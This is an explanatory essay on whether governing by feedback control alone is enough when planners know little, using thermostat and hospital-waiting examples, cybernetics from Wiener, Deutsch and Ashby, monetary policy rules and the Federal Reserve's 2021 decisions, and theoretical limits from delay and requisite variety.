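# Is feedback control enough for good governance when planners know little?

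## What would it mean to govern by feedback control alone?

Feedback control is a method of holding an outcome near a chosen value. A person or device measures the outcome, compares it with the chosen value, acts to reduce the difference, and then measures again. Household thermostats, cruise control in cars, and automatic steering on ships all work this way. Since the 1940s, scientists and political theorists have used the same idea to describe firms and governments. Some people conclude that a government that watches results closely and corrects quickly may not need to understand the society it governs in much detail.

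The conclusion that feedback control is enough appeals because planners do know little. No health ministry can find out why each operating theatre in the country runs late, but it can count the patients who are still waiting. Critics reply that much of the information planners lack never appears in the figures, or appears too late to help. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "feedback", "alone" and "good".

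### One turn of the loop

Suppose a householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. This target is called the set point. A thermometer, the sensor, reads 19. The thermostat compares the reading with the set point, and the difference of one degree is the error. The error closes a switch and the boiler fires, which is the action. The room gets no warmer for a few minutes because the water in the pipes has to heat up first. The time between a change in the system and the effect of the correction is called the delay. When the room reaches 20, the switch opens and the boiler stops, but the radiators are still hot, so the temperature drifts up to perhaps 20.5 before it starts to fall. Then someone opens a window, and the room cools faster until the switch closes again at 19. The open window is a disturbance, meaning anything outside the controller's choice that pushes the outcome off target.

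A controller also has a gain, which is how strongly it reacts to an error of a given size. A cheap thermostat can only turn the boiler fully on or off, while a better one opens the valve slightly for an error of half a degree and wide for an error of three. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in *Cybernetics* (1948) that a badly designed thermostat can send the temperature of a house into violent swings. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the loop as a chain in which an action causes an effect, and the effect causes a new action that should make the next error smaller. On his account, the hard part of the design is calculating the right action from the error.

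Now imagine a hospital whose managers want patients to wait ten weeks on average for a planned operation, such as a hip replacement.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 degrees | An average wait of ten weeks |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Booking records and the monthly report that clerks make from them |
| Comparison | A switch that responds to the difference | A meeting at which managers find the wait at thirteen weeks, three too many |
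| Action | The boiler fires | Saturday operating sessions, agency nurses, transfers to another hospital |
| Disturbance | A cold night, an open window | A flu outbreak, a surgeon's resignation, the closure of a nearby clinic |
| Delay | Minutes | Months, to compile the report, decide, hire staff and work through the list |
| Gain | Heat added per degree of error | Extra sessions per week of excess waiting |

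Every part has a counterpart, but some rows match less closely than others. The householder cares about the room's temperature itself, while the average wait is a proxy measure, a number that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly, here prompt and adequate care. The hospital's sensor also consists of people, who have their own interest in what the report shows.

In the generic feedback loop diagrammed in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), the disturbance enters between the action and the sensor, so the sensor registers only the combined result of the action and the disturbance. The hospital's managers learn that the wait is thirteen weeks, but not whether flu or a resignation caused it. Advocates of feedback see this as a strength, because the managers can add sessions in either case. But it also means that they may add sessions when the problem is a broken lift.

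### Plans and forecasts

A governor has two obvious alternatives to feedback: following a fixed plan without observing what happens, or acting on a forecast. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020), a set of engineering lectures, describes both as making a plan and executing it. They should be treated separately because they require different knowledge.

His example of cruise control illustrates all the methods. A driver who follows a fixed plan finds the pedal position that gives 90 kilometres an hour on the flat and keeps it there, so the car slows down on a hill and stays slow. Cruise control opens the throttle once it detects a small drop in speed. A driver who sees the hill coming can press the pedal before the car slows. This is anticipatory control, which engineers call feedforward. It means acting on the cause of a disturbance, or on a forecast, before the outcome goes wrong.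 It can work better than feedback, which cannot respond until there is some error. But the driver has to see the hill and know roughly how much it will slow the car.

In the hospital, the fixed plan is an annual operating theatre timetable that nobody revises. Under feedback control, managers add the Saturday sessions once the wait has grown. Under anticipatory control, they hire nurses in October because flu usually arrives in January.

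Most real control combines feedback with forecasting. Wiener observed that people shooting ducks try to close the gap between the gun's aim and the place where the duck will be, so their feedback loop includes a forecast. He also compared feedback with devices that correct in advance for a machine's known quirks. Advance correction is useful as long as the quirks stay the same, while feedback performs much the same when they change. This is the main engineering argument for relying on feedback when planners know little, and it explains why the case for feedback looks strongest where conditions change faster than anyone can study them.

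### From the steersman to the state

The link between steering and government is older than control engineering. In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues coined "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman, for the study of control and communication in machines and animals. They chose the term partly to honour an 1868 paper by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on governors, the devices that hold a steam engine at a steady speed. The word "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin.

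Wiener was wary of applying feedback control to politics. He agreed that feedback plays an important part in society. But when the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to give much of his energy to social problems, he declined, partly because he thought good social statistics need long runs of data under nearly constant conditions, which societies do not provide. Pooling steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, for example, teaches little because the process changed how the industry made steel. If he was right, a government can measure social conditions and still have little basis for deciding how strongly to respond.

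Karl Deutsch, a political scientist from Prague, was bolder. He had befriended Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after the Second World War (Taylor and Russett, 2020, *Karl W. Deutsch*), and in *The Nerves of Government* (1963) he treated governing as a form of steering. He wrote that governments have to guide themselves by information about where they stand in relation to their goals and what their latest steps achieved. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985), which sketches a model of the United States Congress based on Deutsch's book, quotes the passage in which he names four quantities that decide whether such steering succeeds.

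Deutsch had in mind the pursuit of a moving target. Load is how far and how fast the target moves relative to its pursuer; for a government, it is how much and how fast the situation changes. Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and acting on it. In the hospital, lag runs from the monthly report to the first Saturday session. The full delay is longer, since it includes the weeks before the report came out and the weeks before the extra sessions shorten the list. Gain is how much each corrective step actually changes behaviour. Lead is the distance between the target's last reported position and its correctly predicted one or, more loosely, how far ahead the government can see.

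According to Deutsch, success becomes less likely as load and lag grow, and more likely as lead grows. More gain also helps, but only up to a point. Wiener had described what happens beyond that point in a ship's steering engine. If the response is delayed and too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism swings until it breaks down. Similarly, hospital managers who hire fifty nurses based on January's waiting list may not get them until June, when the list has already shrunk, and may then cut so many staff that it grows again.

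These claims describe the direction of each effect without giving a formula, and Deutsch said only that such things could be measured in principle. They are still useful because they turn "does the government respond?" into questions that can be answered, such as how many weeks officials take to notice a change and how many more they take to act.

Even Deutsch, who applied the steering analogy to politics much more extensively than Wiener would, did not have feedback alone in mind. His steersman was already using anticipatory control, because lead is a measure of forecasting. In the passages that Powell quotes, Deutsch also allowed that the goal itself may change, and that in some organisations changing goals is part of the feedback process.

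### Three meanings of "alone"

One meaning of governing by feedback control alone is that the governor has no model. A model is anything in a controller, written down or not, that represents how the system or its disturbances behave. A hospital without one might add a Saturday session for every week of waiting above ten and cancel a session for every week below, without asking why the list grew. Engineers will think of this meaning first. Doing without a model is harder than it looks, since even a thermostat depends on somebody knowing that burning fuel warms a room. If the installer wired the switch backwards, the heating would turn off when the house got cold. How far a controller can do without such knowledge is a technical question, on which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and his successors had definite results.

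"Alone" can also mean that nobody debates the target. The target comes from outside the loop, which only adjusts the means of reaching it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the householder has to decide whether 20 degrees is right. A hospital run this way could bring its average wait down to ten weeks and keep it there for years, while fifty people with awkward conditions wait a year each. The hospital would still be meeting its target, and someone outside the loop would have to ask whether the average was the right thing to hold down.

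Or it can mean that the people on the spot have no discretion and only carry out the correction that the rule calls for. A nurse who notices that a woman far down the list has begun to fall at home cannot move her up. Wiener gives a case in between. A railway signalman works from indicators that show the true position of every switch and signal, because snow may have bent an arm or frost locked a switch since he pulled the lever. He is a human link in a feedback loop, and he still has choices. But he is "not altogether a free agent", because interlocks between the levers prevent him from setting some of the most disastrous combinations. The interlocks are not feedback, because they rule out a collision course before there is any error to report.

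A government can rely on feedback alone in one of these senses but not in another. A ministry could keep an elaborate model of hospital queues and reopen its targets every year, yet leave nurses no room for judgement. Another could trust its nurses completely but forbid any discussion of the target. Whether feedback alone is enough therefore depends on which sense is meant. Evidence that a simple rule holds waits steady supports governing without a model, but it doesn't show whether ten weeks was worth aiming at or whether the staff would have done better using their own judgement.

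### What planners are missing

Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of particular circumstances that is spread over many people, so that nobody has all of it. A bus driver knows which junction floods and a shopkeeper knows which supplier delivers late, but no office has both facts on file. The economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central planning on this dispersal of knowledge.

Tacit knowledge, a central subject for the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people use but cannot fully state. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they stay upright. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil, which few people could describe muscle by muscle. We decide to pick it up, and the movement proceeds by reducing the distance left to the pencil. Wiener adds that this conscious loop needs support from other feedbacks, which keep the muscles in tone, and that a single feedback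 cannot in general stabilise a system with so many joints. The person does not need to know about muscles because other parts of the nervous system handle them, which suggests that planners can know little only if others handle the details.

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to attempts at control. Road traffic is an everyday example. When a city widens a road, the jams ease, and people who used to take the train begin to drive. A hospital is also part of such a system. When waits fall, family doctors may refer patients they would otherwise have treated themselves, and the waiting list fills up again. An engineering textbook site at Caltech covers such cases by defining feedback as the interaction of connected systems that each influence the other. This mutual influence is easy to overlook with a thermostat, because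 the boiler does not affect the weather.

### What "good" requires

Good governance here requires at least stable outcomes. Waits should stay near ten weeks rather than swing between four and thirty. Engineers judge a controller by this standard, and it is the one that feedback can do most to meet.

Stability does little good if the target is bad. A thermostat, for example, can hold a nursery at 35 degrees. Good governance therefore also requires targets that the people affected have reason to want, and a way to find out when they have stopped wanting them.

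A government that relies on feedback alone also has to survive its surprises, because feedback can only correct an error after it has happened. A hospital that learns from a month of long waits can do better the next month. But if it learns from a fire that its exits were locked, unlocking them afterwards doesn't help the patients who were trapped inside.

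## How much can feedback achieve without understanding the system?

A governor can bring an outcome to its target while knowing very little about what drives it, and a few lines of algebra show how. Suppose that the outcome y depends on a lever u, which the governor controls, and on everything else, d, which the governor does not control:

y = bu + d

Here b is how far the outcome moves when the lever moves by one unit. The governor knows neither b nor d. Each period the governor measures the error e, the target minus y, and moves the lever by k times e, where k is the gain the governor chooses.

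Moving the lever by ke moves the outcome by kbe, so that much of the error disappears:

next error = e − kbe = (1 − kb)e

The disturbance d has dropped out because it is the same before and after the correction, so it doesn't affect how far the correction moves the outcome. Each period multiplies the error by 1 − kb. The error therefore shrinks toward zero if 1 − kb lies between −1 and 1, which is true when kb lies between 0 and 2.

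A room is 10 degrees too cold, and its heater has a numbered dial. Each notch warms the room by half a degree (b = 0.5), but the householder doesn't know that. She turns the dial up one notch for every degree of error (k = 1). Ten notches warm the room by 5 degrees, which leaves an error of 5. Five more notches leave 2.5, and the next round leaves 1.25. After ten rounds the error is about a hundredth of a degree.

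A heater three times as strong (b = 1.5) would overshoot by 5 degrees, then fall short by 2.5, and still settle. With k = 1 the method works for every b between 0 and 2, so the householder can know little about b. If she suspects that b could be anything from 0.1 to 4, she can choose k = 0.4 and the method will still work across the whole range. Correction may be slow, however, and at b = 0.1 she would need 17 rounds to halve the error.

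Now suppose she has the sign wrong, and each notch cools the room by half a degree. The multiplier becomes 1.5, and the error grows from 10 degrees to 15 and then 22.5. Every correction makes the room colder, and the colder it gets, the further she turns the dial. A hospital manager could make the same mistake in good faith by adding operating sessions to shorten the wait. If each extra session prompted family doctors to refer more patients than it treated, the wait would grow with every session added.

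So the governor still has to know a few things:

- Which way the lever works.
- Roughly how strong it could be at most. With k = 1 and b = 3, the room would go from 10 degrees too cold to 20 too hot and then 40 too cold.
- What the outcome really is. If the thermometer reads one degree high, the room stays one degree too cold for ever, and nothing inside the loop reveals it.
- That each correction takes effect before the next measurement, since delay narrows the range of safe gains.
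- That the lever can move far enough. A heater on its highest setting cannot correct anything more.

The disturbance also has to stay constant for a while. If d rises by one unit every period and kb is 0.5, the outcome settles two units above the target, because the governor is always correcting for the previous period's disturbance. Even so, these requirements are few compared with what a planner would need to calculate the right setting in advance.

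### Changing the rule at random

Ashby thought that trial and error could supply the first item on the list, the direction of the lever, though it seems like something a governor has to learn by study. His stated aim throughout was to find out how to restore normal function to a sick organism "of fearful complexity". In the 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine of linked units, to demonstrate how such a system might right itself.

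The homeostat has two feedback loops, as *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes. One is ordinary feedback among the units. The other monitors a few essential variables, each with a lower and an upper bound, and does nothing while they stay within bounds. When one of them crosses a bound, the machine switches its own connections to a new setting at random, and the ordinary loop then runs with those connections. If that setting also fails, the machine switches again, until it reaches one that keeps the essential variables within bounds. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

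The householder with the wrong sign could do the same, without ever having to find out why her old rule failed. Suppose she tolerates errors up to 20 degrees. When the error reaches 22.5, she tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the dial up or down in response to cold. If she gets the right direction, the next error is 11.25 and the room recovers. If not, the error soon passes the limit again and she tosses again.

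Ashby's example, which Principia Cybernetica Web reprints, is an aircraft whose automatic pilot acts in the wrong direction and tips the plane further over. A homeostat that started out acting in the wrong direction would also tip the plane further, but only until the growing tilt triggered a change of setting. If the plane was high enough not to crash first, the homeostat would level it once it reached a suitable setting, and would correct ordinary disturbances from then on.

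In lecture slides on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) separates the two kinds of disturbance that Ashby had in mind. The ordinary loop handles frequent, small disturbances to the main variables, while the slower loop is for rare, lasting changes in how the system itself works. For a hospital, a flu outbreak is the first kind. A new contract that makes surgeons unwilling to work on Saturdays is the second, because the old correction no longer works.

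The search can take a very long time. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with an even chance of landing on a suitable setting, and settles only when all ten are suitable at once. Each try has a one in 1,024 chance of success, so the search takes 1,024 tries on average. With twenty parts, it takes more than a million. A homeostat can switch settings quickly, but a ministry may need a year to see whether a new policy has worked, and with every failed try, something essential has gone outside its acceptable range. The homeostat also has no memory, so a disturbance it has met before takes as much searching as a new one.

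How long the search takes depends on whether the parts must succeed together. If each of the twenty could keep a good setting once it had found one, while the others went on searching, the whole system would need only about six tries on average. This requires parts that don't disturb one another much, and simulations of the homeostat do settle faster when the units have fewer connections. A country with twenty fairly separate local health services can therefore let each one keep what works while the others go on searching, which a single tightly connected service cannot do.

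A random search may also never end. Ashby claimed that every isolated system obeying fixed laws moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an admiring set of notes on his work, calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states for ever. Someone also has to give the homeostat a range of settings that includes a stable one, and choose the essential variables and their bounds.

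### Phillips's three corrections

Economic policy best shows how much the simple rule can achieve in practice, because central banks have adjusted one main policy tool for decades and economists have records of what the banks knew at the time. A. W. Phillips, an economist trained as an electrical engineer, applied the engineers' methods to economic policy in 1954. He imagined a government trying to hold national production at a chosen level by raising or lowering total spending, and he distinguished three ways of responding to a shortfall.

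Under a proportional policy, extra spending is proportional to the current shortfall. This reduces the shortfall but cannot eliminate it, because if the shortfall disappeared, the extra spending would too, and the shortfall would return. In the notation used above, setting the lever at k times the current error leaves a fraction 1/(1 + kb) of the original error, or half of it when kb = 1.

An integral policy responds to the sum of all past shortfalls, so the spending continues after the error has gone. The householder was using an integral policy without knowing it, because the position of her dial was the running total of her corrections. That total also cancels d. Engineers would describe the total as a minimal model of a constant disturbance, an idea that leads to the internal model principle.

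Integral control tends to overshoot because it compensates for past errors. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car set to 60 that cannot reach that speed uphill. The controller may then drive at 80 downhill to bring the average back to 60. The usual remedy is Phillips's other correction, the derivative policy, which responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings by opposing rapid movement.

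Later economists continued to use Phillips's scheme. In *Monetary Policy Rules with PID Control Features*, Shepherd, Muñoz Torres and Saridakis fitted rules with all three corrections to interest rates in Britain, the United States and the euro area, and concluded that the scheme is a useful framework for estimating how central banks behave. *Stabilization Theory and Policy*, a review of Phillips's influence after fifty years, relates his rules to those economists later derived by minimising squared deviations from target. It also describes the main difficulty these rules met, the Lucas critique, which is the objection that people look ahead and may change their behaviour when the policy rule changes.

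### Errors that nobody can measure

A central bank's usual lever is a short-term interest rate. Raising it slows spending and, in time, inflation, so the sign is not in much doubt. The best-known feedback rule for setting it comes from the economist John Taylor, who published it in 1993. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, write a version of it like this:

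interest rate = natural rate of interest + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) − 1.0 × (unemployment − natural rate of unemployment)

The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation stays steady, and the natural rate of interest is the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that goes with that level of unemployment. Suppose inflation is 3 percent, the inflation target is 2 percent, the natural rate of interest is 2 percent, and unemployment is at its natural rate of 5 percent. The rule gives an interest rate of 5.5 percent. But if the bank believes the natural rate of unemployment is 4 percent, it wrongly concludes that the economy has slack and sets the interest rate at 4.5 percent.

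Taylor's rule is a feedback rule, but one of the two errors it responds to is the gap between a figure officials can measure and one nobody can observe, such as the natural rate of unemployment. Even in hindsight, the methods that Orphanides and Williams compare put that rate between 4.2 and 6.5 percent for 1970, and between 6.2 and 9.8 percent for 1980. Officials have to estimate it without hindsight. Even if one standard statistical method is assumed to be right, its estimates at the time typically differ from its later ones by 0.66 percentage points for the natural rate of unemployment and 1.44 for the natural rate of interest. The differences can be twice as large when one method's estimates at the time are compared with another method's later estimates. At the estimated rate of decay, an error in estimating the natural rate of unemployment takes more than three years to shrink by half.

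Taylor's original rule has the same problem because it uses the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found that the interest rates the rule recommends using the figures officials had at the time differ considerably from those it recommends using later, revised figures. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, applied the rule to the data published during the 1970s and got interest rates not greatly different from the ones actually set. This suggests that the rule would not have prevented the high American inflation of that decade, although revised data can give the impression that it would have. American policymakers around 1970 took the natural rate of unemployment to be about 4 percent, whereas later estimates put it near 6, so by those estimates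 they were aiming too low.

The problem also extends to other countries and more recent years. In *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, Grigoli, Herman and colleagues found that country teams at the International Monetary Fund tend to overestimate slack, especially in recessions, and that their estimates remain uncertain for several years. Only a small share of the later revisions was predictable, so officials cannot correct the estimates simply by subtracting the usual error.

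### A rule that ignores the natural rates

If the unobservable numbers cause the damage, a central bank can try a rule that doesn't use them. Orphanides and Williams propose starting from last quarter's interest rate and changing it in response to inflation and to the change in unemployment:

change in interest rate = 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

If inflation is one point too high and unemployment is steady, the bank raises the rate by 0.35 points, and does so again every quarter until inflation comes down. If unemployment also fell by a tenth of a point over the quarter, the bank adds about 0.6. It doesn't need to estimate the normal level of unemployment. This is a difference rule, and it closely resembles the householder's method because the response to inflation, added up over time, is an integral policy.

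To test it, Orphanides and Williams built a small model of the American economy from data for 1969 to 2002, in which inflation and unemployment depend partly on the past and partly on what people expect. They varied how badly the central bank misjudges the natural rates. The table shows the resulting loss, which is a weighted sum of the variability of inflation, unemployment and interest rates. A lower loss is better. The "flexible" rules combine Taylor's responses with those of the difference rule.

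| Rule | No misjudgement | As estimated from history | Twice as large | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Flexible rule tuned for perfect knowledge | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Flexible rule tuned for historical errors | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

A bank that ignores the natural rates does surprisingly well. Its loss is about a fifth higher than that of the best-informed rule when knowledge is perfect, but less than a third of that rule's loss when the bank makes errors as large as those made historically. The flexible rule tuned for historical errors does slightly better still when errors are that large, so a noisy estimate is useful to a bank that knows how noisy it is, though few banks do. In this model, underestimating one's ignorance does much more harm than exaggerating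 it, so Orphanides and Williams advise policymakers to act as if they were less certain than they think they are.

Another simulation imitated the 1970s by letting both natural rates rise by 1.5 points over two and a half years while officials' estimates caught up slowly. Under the flexible rule tuned for perfect knowledge, inflation peaked nearly 7 points above where it started and was still almost 3 points too high after seven years. The difference rule did not prevent the initial rise, but it brought inflation back down much sooner. In a reversed simulation resembling the 1990s, with a falling natural rate of unemployment, the flexible rule pushed inflation down by almost 6 points.

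This result depends, however, on how people form expectations. In the main model, people look ahead. They know that the bank starts each quarter from the last quarter's rate, so they expect a small increase to persist and change their spending now. Orphanides and Williams also tried a model in which people mostly extrapolate from the past. There the difference rule had a loss of 5.13, compared with 2.53 for the flexible rule tuned for perfect knowledge, even when that rule's user made errors of the historical size. The difference rule did slightly better only when the errors were three times as large. The best response to inflation also depends on the model, and it rose from 0.35 to 1.28 when they gave equal weight to three models. In a later draft, Orphanides and Williams found that central banks should also respond more strongly to inflation when the public is still learning how the economy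 works. A central bank can therefore set policy without knowing the natural rates, but it still needs some view of how people form expectations.

Jonathan Parker, an economist who commented on Orphanides and Williams, doubted that the bank should discard the estimates. He thought the three models too alike to prove much, and showed that an estimate based on the age structure of the workforce was nearly the same at the time as in hindsight. If he is right, some of the ignorance can be reduced. Janet Yellen, who had helped to set American interest rates in the 1990s, pointed out that the committee relied mainly on judgement and forecasts. She valued rules as a benchmark, and thought the committee should have a sensible explanation for departing from them.

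### The inflation of 2021

Two decades later the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did depart from them. It held its rate near zero throughout 2021 while inflation rose, began to raise it only in March 2022, and saw inflation peak that year at a level not reached in four decades. Orphanides (2024), in *Enhancing resilience with natural growth targeting*, compares its decisions with a descendant of the difference rule:

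change in interest rate = 0.5 × (forecast growth of national income − natural growth)

Both growth rates include inflation. Natural growth is the 2 percent inflation target plus the growth of what the economy can sustainably produce. If forecasters expect income to grow by 6 percent and natural growth is 4 percent, the bank raises its rate by one point. Actual policy had stayed fairly close to this rule since the early 1990s, but in 2021 the Federal Reserve's rate was more than a point below the rule's rate in every quarter, and 1.62 points below on average.

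This is decent evidence that a simple rule can serve as a warning, but weaker evidence for this particular rule, because versions of Taylor's rule also pointed to higher rates in 2021. Orphanides compares the interest rates the rule prescribed with the actual rates. He does not simulate how much lower inflation would have been under the rule, and part of the rise in inflation came from supply disruptions.

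The Federal Reserve delayed because it had promised in September 2020 to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on course to exceed it for a time. In November 2021 its chair, Jerome Powell, said the test for raising rates was still not met because the economy was not at maximum employment. Nobody can observe that maximum, so the Fed had to judge it, much as it had to make the judgement that went wrong in the 1970s. The promise also replaced an earlier one that depended on the committee's confidence about where the economy was heading. The Fed had moved towards purer feedback by waiting for outcomes, and Orphanides blames this for much of the mistake.

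The Fed had also changed what it counted as an error. *Did the Fed Do What It Said?* (Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after 2020 the bank reacted to average inflation rather than current inflation, as it had announced. A bank that targets the average follows years of low inflation with a period above target, like the car making up time downhill. However, averaging may not explain all of the high inflation. In simulations from *How Much Has the Fed's New Policy Framework Contributed to Inflation?* (Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues, 2024), averaging combined with a lopsided response to output growth produced more inflation than a standard Taylor rule up to mid-2021, while averaging alone produced less after 2021.

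The growth rule requires less knowledge than Taylor's, but it still requires an estimate of how fast the economy's capacity is growing. Orphanides reports that mistakes about this growth are about ten times smaller than mistakes about the level of the output gap. The rule also needs forecasts for the next few quarters to work well. The Federal Reserve publishes a version that uses only past inflation and unemployment, and during the pandemic its settings were erratic, while versions based on short-term forecasts did much better. The most successful form of the rule is therefore partly anticipatory control. The rule can also give an interest rate that is too low to set. In the second quarter of 2020 it gave a rate below minus 3 percent, which the Federal Reserve could not set, so it bought assets instead. Forecasts can also be out of date. The survey behind the rule's setting for the first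 quarter of 2020 dates from mid-February, before forecasters knew what the pandemic would do, and the Federal Reserve made its emergency cuts in March using information that the survey did not contain.

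## What can feedback alone not do, even in theory?

A better rule might have spared the Federal Reserve some of its trouble in 2021. Other failures would occur under any rule, because they result from how a feedback loop gets its information or which responses it has available. Engineers and mathematicians have derived several such limits. Each rests on assumptions, and a governor who can avoid an assumption can sometimes escape the limit.

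### The error has to come first

Feedback alone, or error control, cannot stop a disturbance from causing an error, because it responds only after the error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with the way a cow regulates its blood temperature. A centre in the cow's brain acts like a thermostat, making the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. Yet when an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature rises without falling first. Nerves in the skin detect the cold air, and the cow starts making heat before its blood cools. The thermostat-like centre acts only as a reserve. Conant and Ashby concluded that error control is "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

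Feedback alone cannot fully cancel a disturbance, because it gets information about the disturbance only through the error it is meant to prevent. Ashby explained this with a water bath controlled by a thermostat. The thermostat cannot detect someone coming with a cold flask, and gets no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. If it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would never get that information, and so would have no basis for keeping the temperature constant.

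The householder with the numbered dial could bring an error of 10 degrees down to almost nothing because her disturbance stayed the same throughout. Even then, she needed ten rounds, and the room was cold in the meantime. Suppose instead that a new, independent shock arrives every period, and that each shock lasts. If every correction removes the whole error (kb = 1), she removes the last shock just as the next one arrives, so the error always equals the latest shock. The variance of the error is the variance of a single shock divided by kb(2 − kb), so no other gain gives a smaller variance than kb = 1.

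Feedback cannot correct shocks that don't last, and trying to correct them adds to the error. Suppose the disturbances to a hospital's waiting time are unrelated from month to month. If managers correct the whole of last month's error (kb = 1), the disturbance they are responding to has already gone. This month's error is then the new disturbance plus their correction, and its variance is twice what it would have been if they had done nothing. Feedback helps because many disturbances persist, which makes this month's error evidence about next month's. With kb = 1, the managers do better than nothing only if the correlation between one month's disturbance and the next is above one half. At a correlation of 0.9, they cut the variance to a fifth of what it would be if they did nothing.

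Conant and Ashby's verdict is harsh on planners who know little, because it compares feedback with a regulator that detects every cause and knows its effect. A hospital that sees a flu outbreak coming but misjudges its effect by a fifth will still have an error, which it can't correct unless somebody measures how long patients wait. The cow has both mechanisms, which supports combining them more than it supports giving up error control.

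### Old measurements

The householder could use any kb between 0 and 2 because each correction took effect before her next measurement. Suppose that her measurements are n periods old. The rule becomes:

next error = current error − kb × (error n periods ago)

Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, give the exact condition for the error to die away, which they credit to Levin and May. In this notation it is:

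0 < kb < 2 sin(π / (2(2n + 1)))

The upper limit on each correction is 2 times the reported error without delay, 1 times with measurements one period old, and 0.618 times with measurements two periods old. For a hospital that acts every month on figures six months old, the limit is 0.24 times, so the managers have to correct less than a quarter of the reported error each month.

The next table shows a room that starts 10 degrees too cold. Positive numbers are degrees below the target, and negative numbers are degrees above it.

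| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kb = 1.2, no delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kb = 1.2, one period of delay | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |
| kb = 0.5, one period of delay | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a gain of kb = 1.2 and a one-period delay, the room is 2 degrees too hot in period 2, but the householder's reading still shows it as 10 degrees too cold, as it was the period before. She therefore adds another 12 degrees of heat. Each swing is larger than the last. Without the delay, the same gain would have settled the room's temperature in three or four periods.

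Delay also increases how much ignorance slows correction. Without delay, the householder could safely choose k = 0.4 even though she suspected that b could be anything from 0.1 to 4. With readings two periods old, she has to keep k below about 0.15 in case the heater is the strongest one. If it turns out to be the weakest, she will need more than 40 rounds to halve the error, compared with 17 without the delay.

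If she knows b, she can subtract the corrections already on their way and respond only to the rest, but that requires the knowledge she was trying to do without. Otherwise, she can wait for each correction to show up in her readings before she makes another. With readings two periods old, this means acting every third period. The limit of 2 then applies again, though a new disturbance may go uncorrected for longer. Faster reporting also helps. Ashby mentions merchants who sent messages by cable so that a port could prepare for a ship with perishable cargo.

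The limit is tighter still when corrections interfere with one another. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, extends the condition to pairs of outcomes. For example, a hospital might have one queue for planned operations and another for emergency care. Moving staff to emergency care lengthens the queue for operations. Operating sooner shortens the emergency queue, because fewer patients deteriorate while they wait. If each side effect is a little over half as strong as the intended effect, and the figures are one month old, Matsunaga's condition requires each correction to remove less than about 59 percent of the error in its own queue, compared with up to 100 percent if the queues were separate.

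### Too few responses

A governor with instant and perfect information can still have too few responses to control the outcome. Ashby showed this with a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, aiming for as few different outcomes as possible across the rows. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. One of Ashby's tables has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. At most three rows can therefore share an outcome, so the nine disturbances lead to at least three different outcomes. He called this limit the law of requisite variety.

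A more general version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities has log₂ n bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives the law in a form that it credits to Aulin:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

- H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome, which the governor wants to keep small.
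- H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will come.
- H(R) is the variety of responses that the governor uses.
- H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the governor has one definite response to each disturbance, and large if the governor is guessing.
- K is buffering, the part of the disturbance that the system absorbs without any response, as thick walls do for a room.

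The proof begins with the joint uncertainty about the disturbance and the response, which has the same total when added up in either order, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). It then assumes that, for a fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Someone who knows the response is then at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance, so H(D|R) is no greater than H(E|R). H(E|R) is in turn no greater than H(E), because knowing the response cannot on average add to the uncertainty. Together, these steps give the inequality without K. If the system absorbs some disturbances, H(D|R) can exceed H(E|R) by up to K bits, and the limit falls by the same amount.

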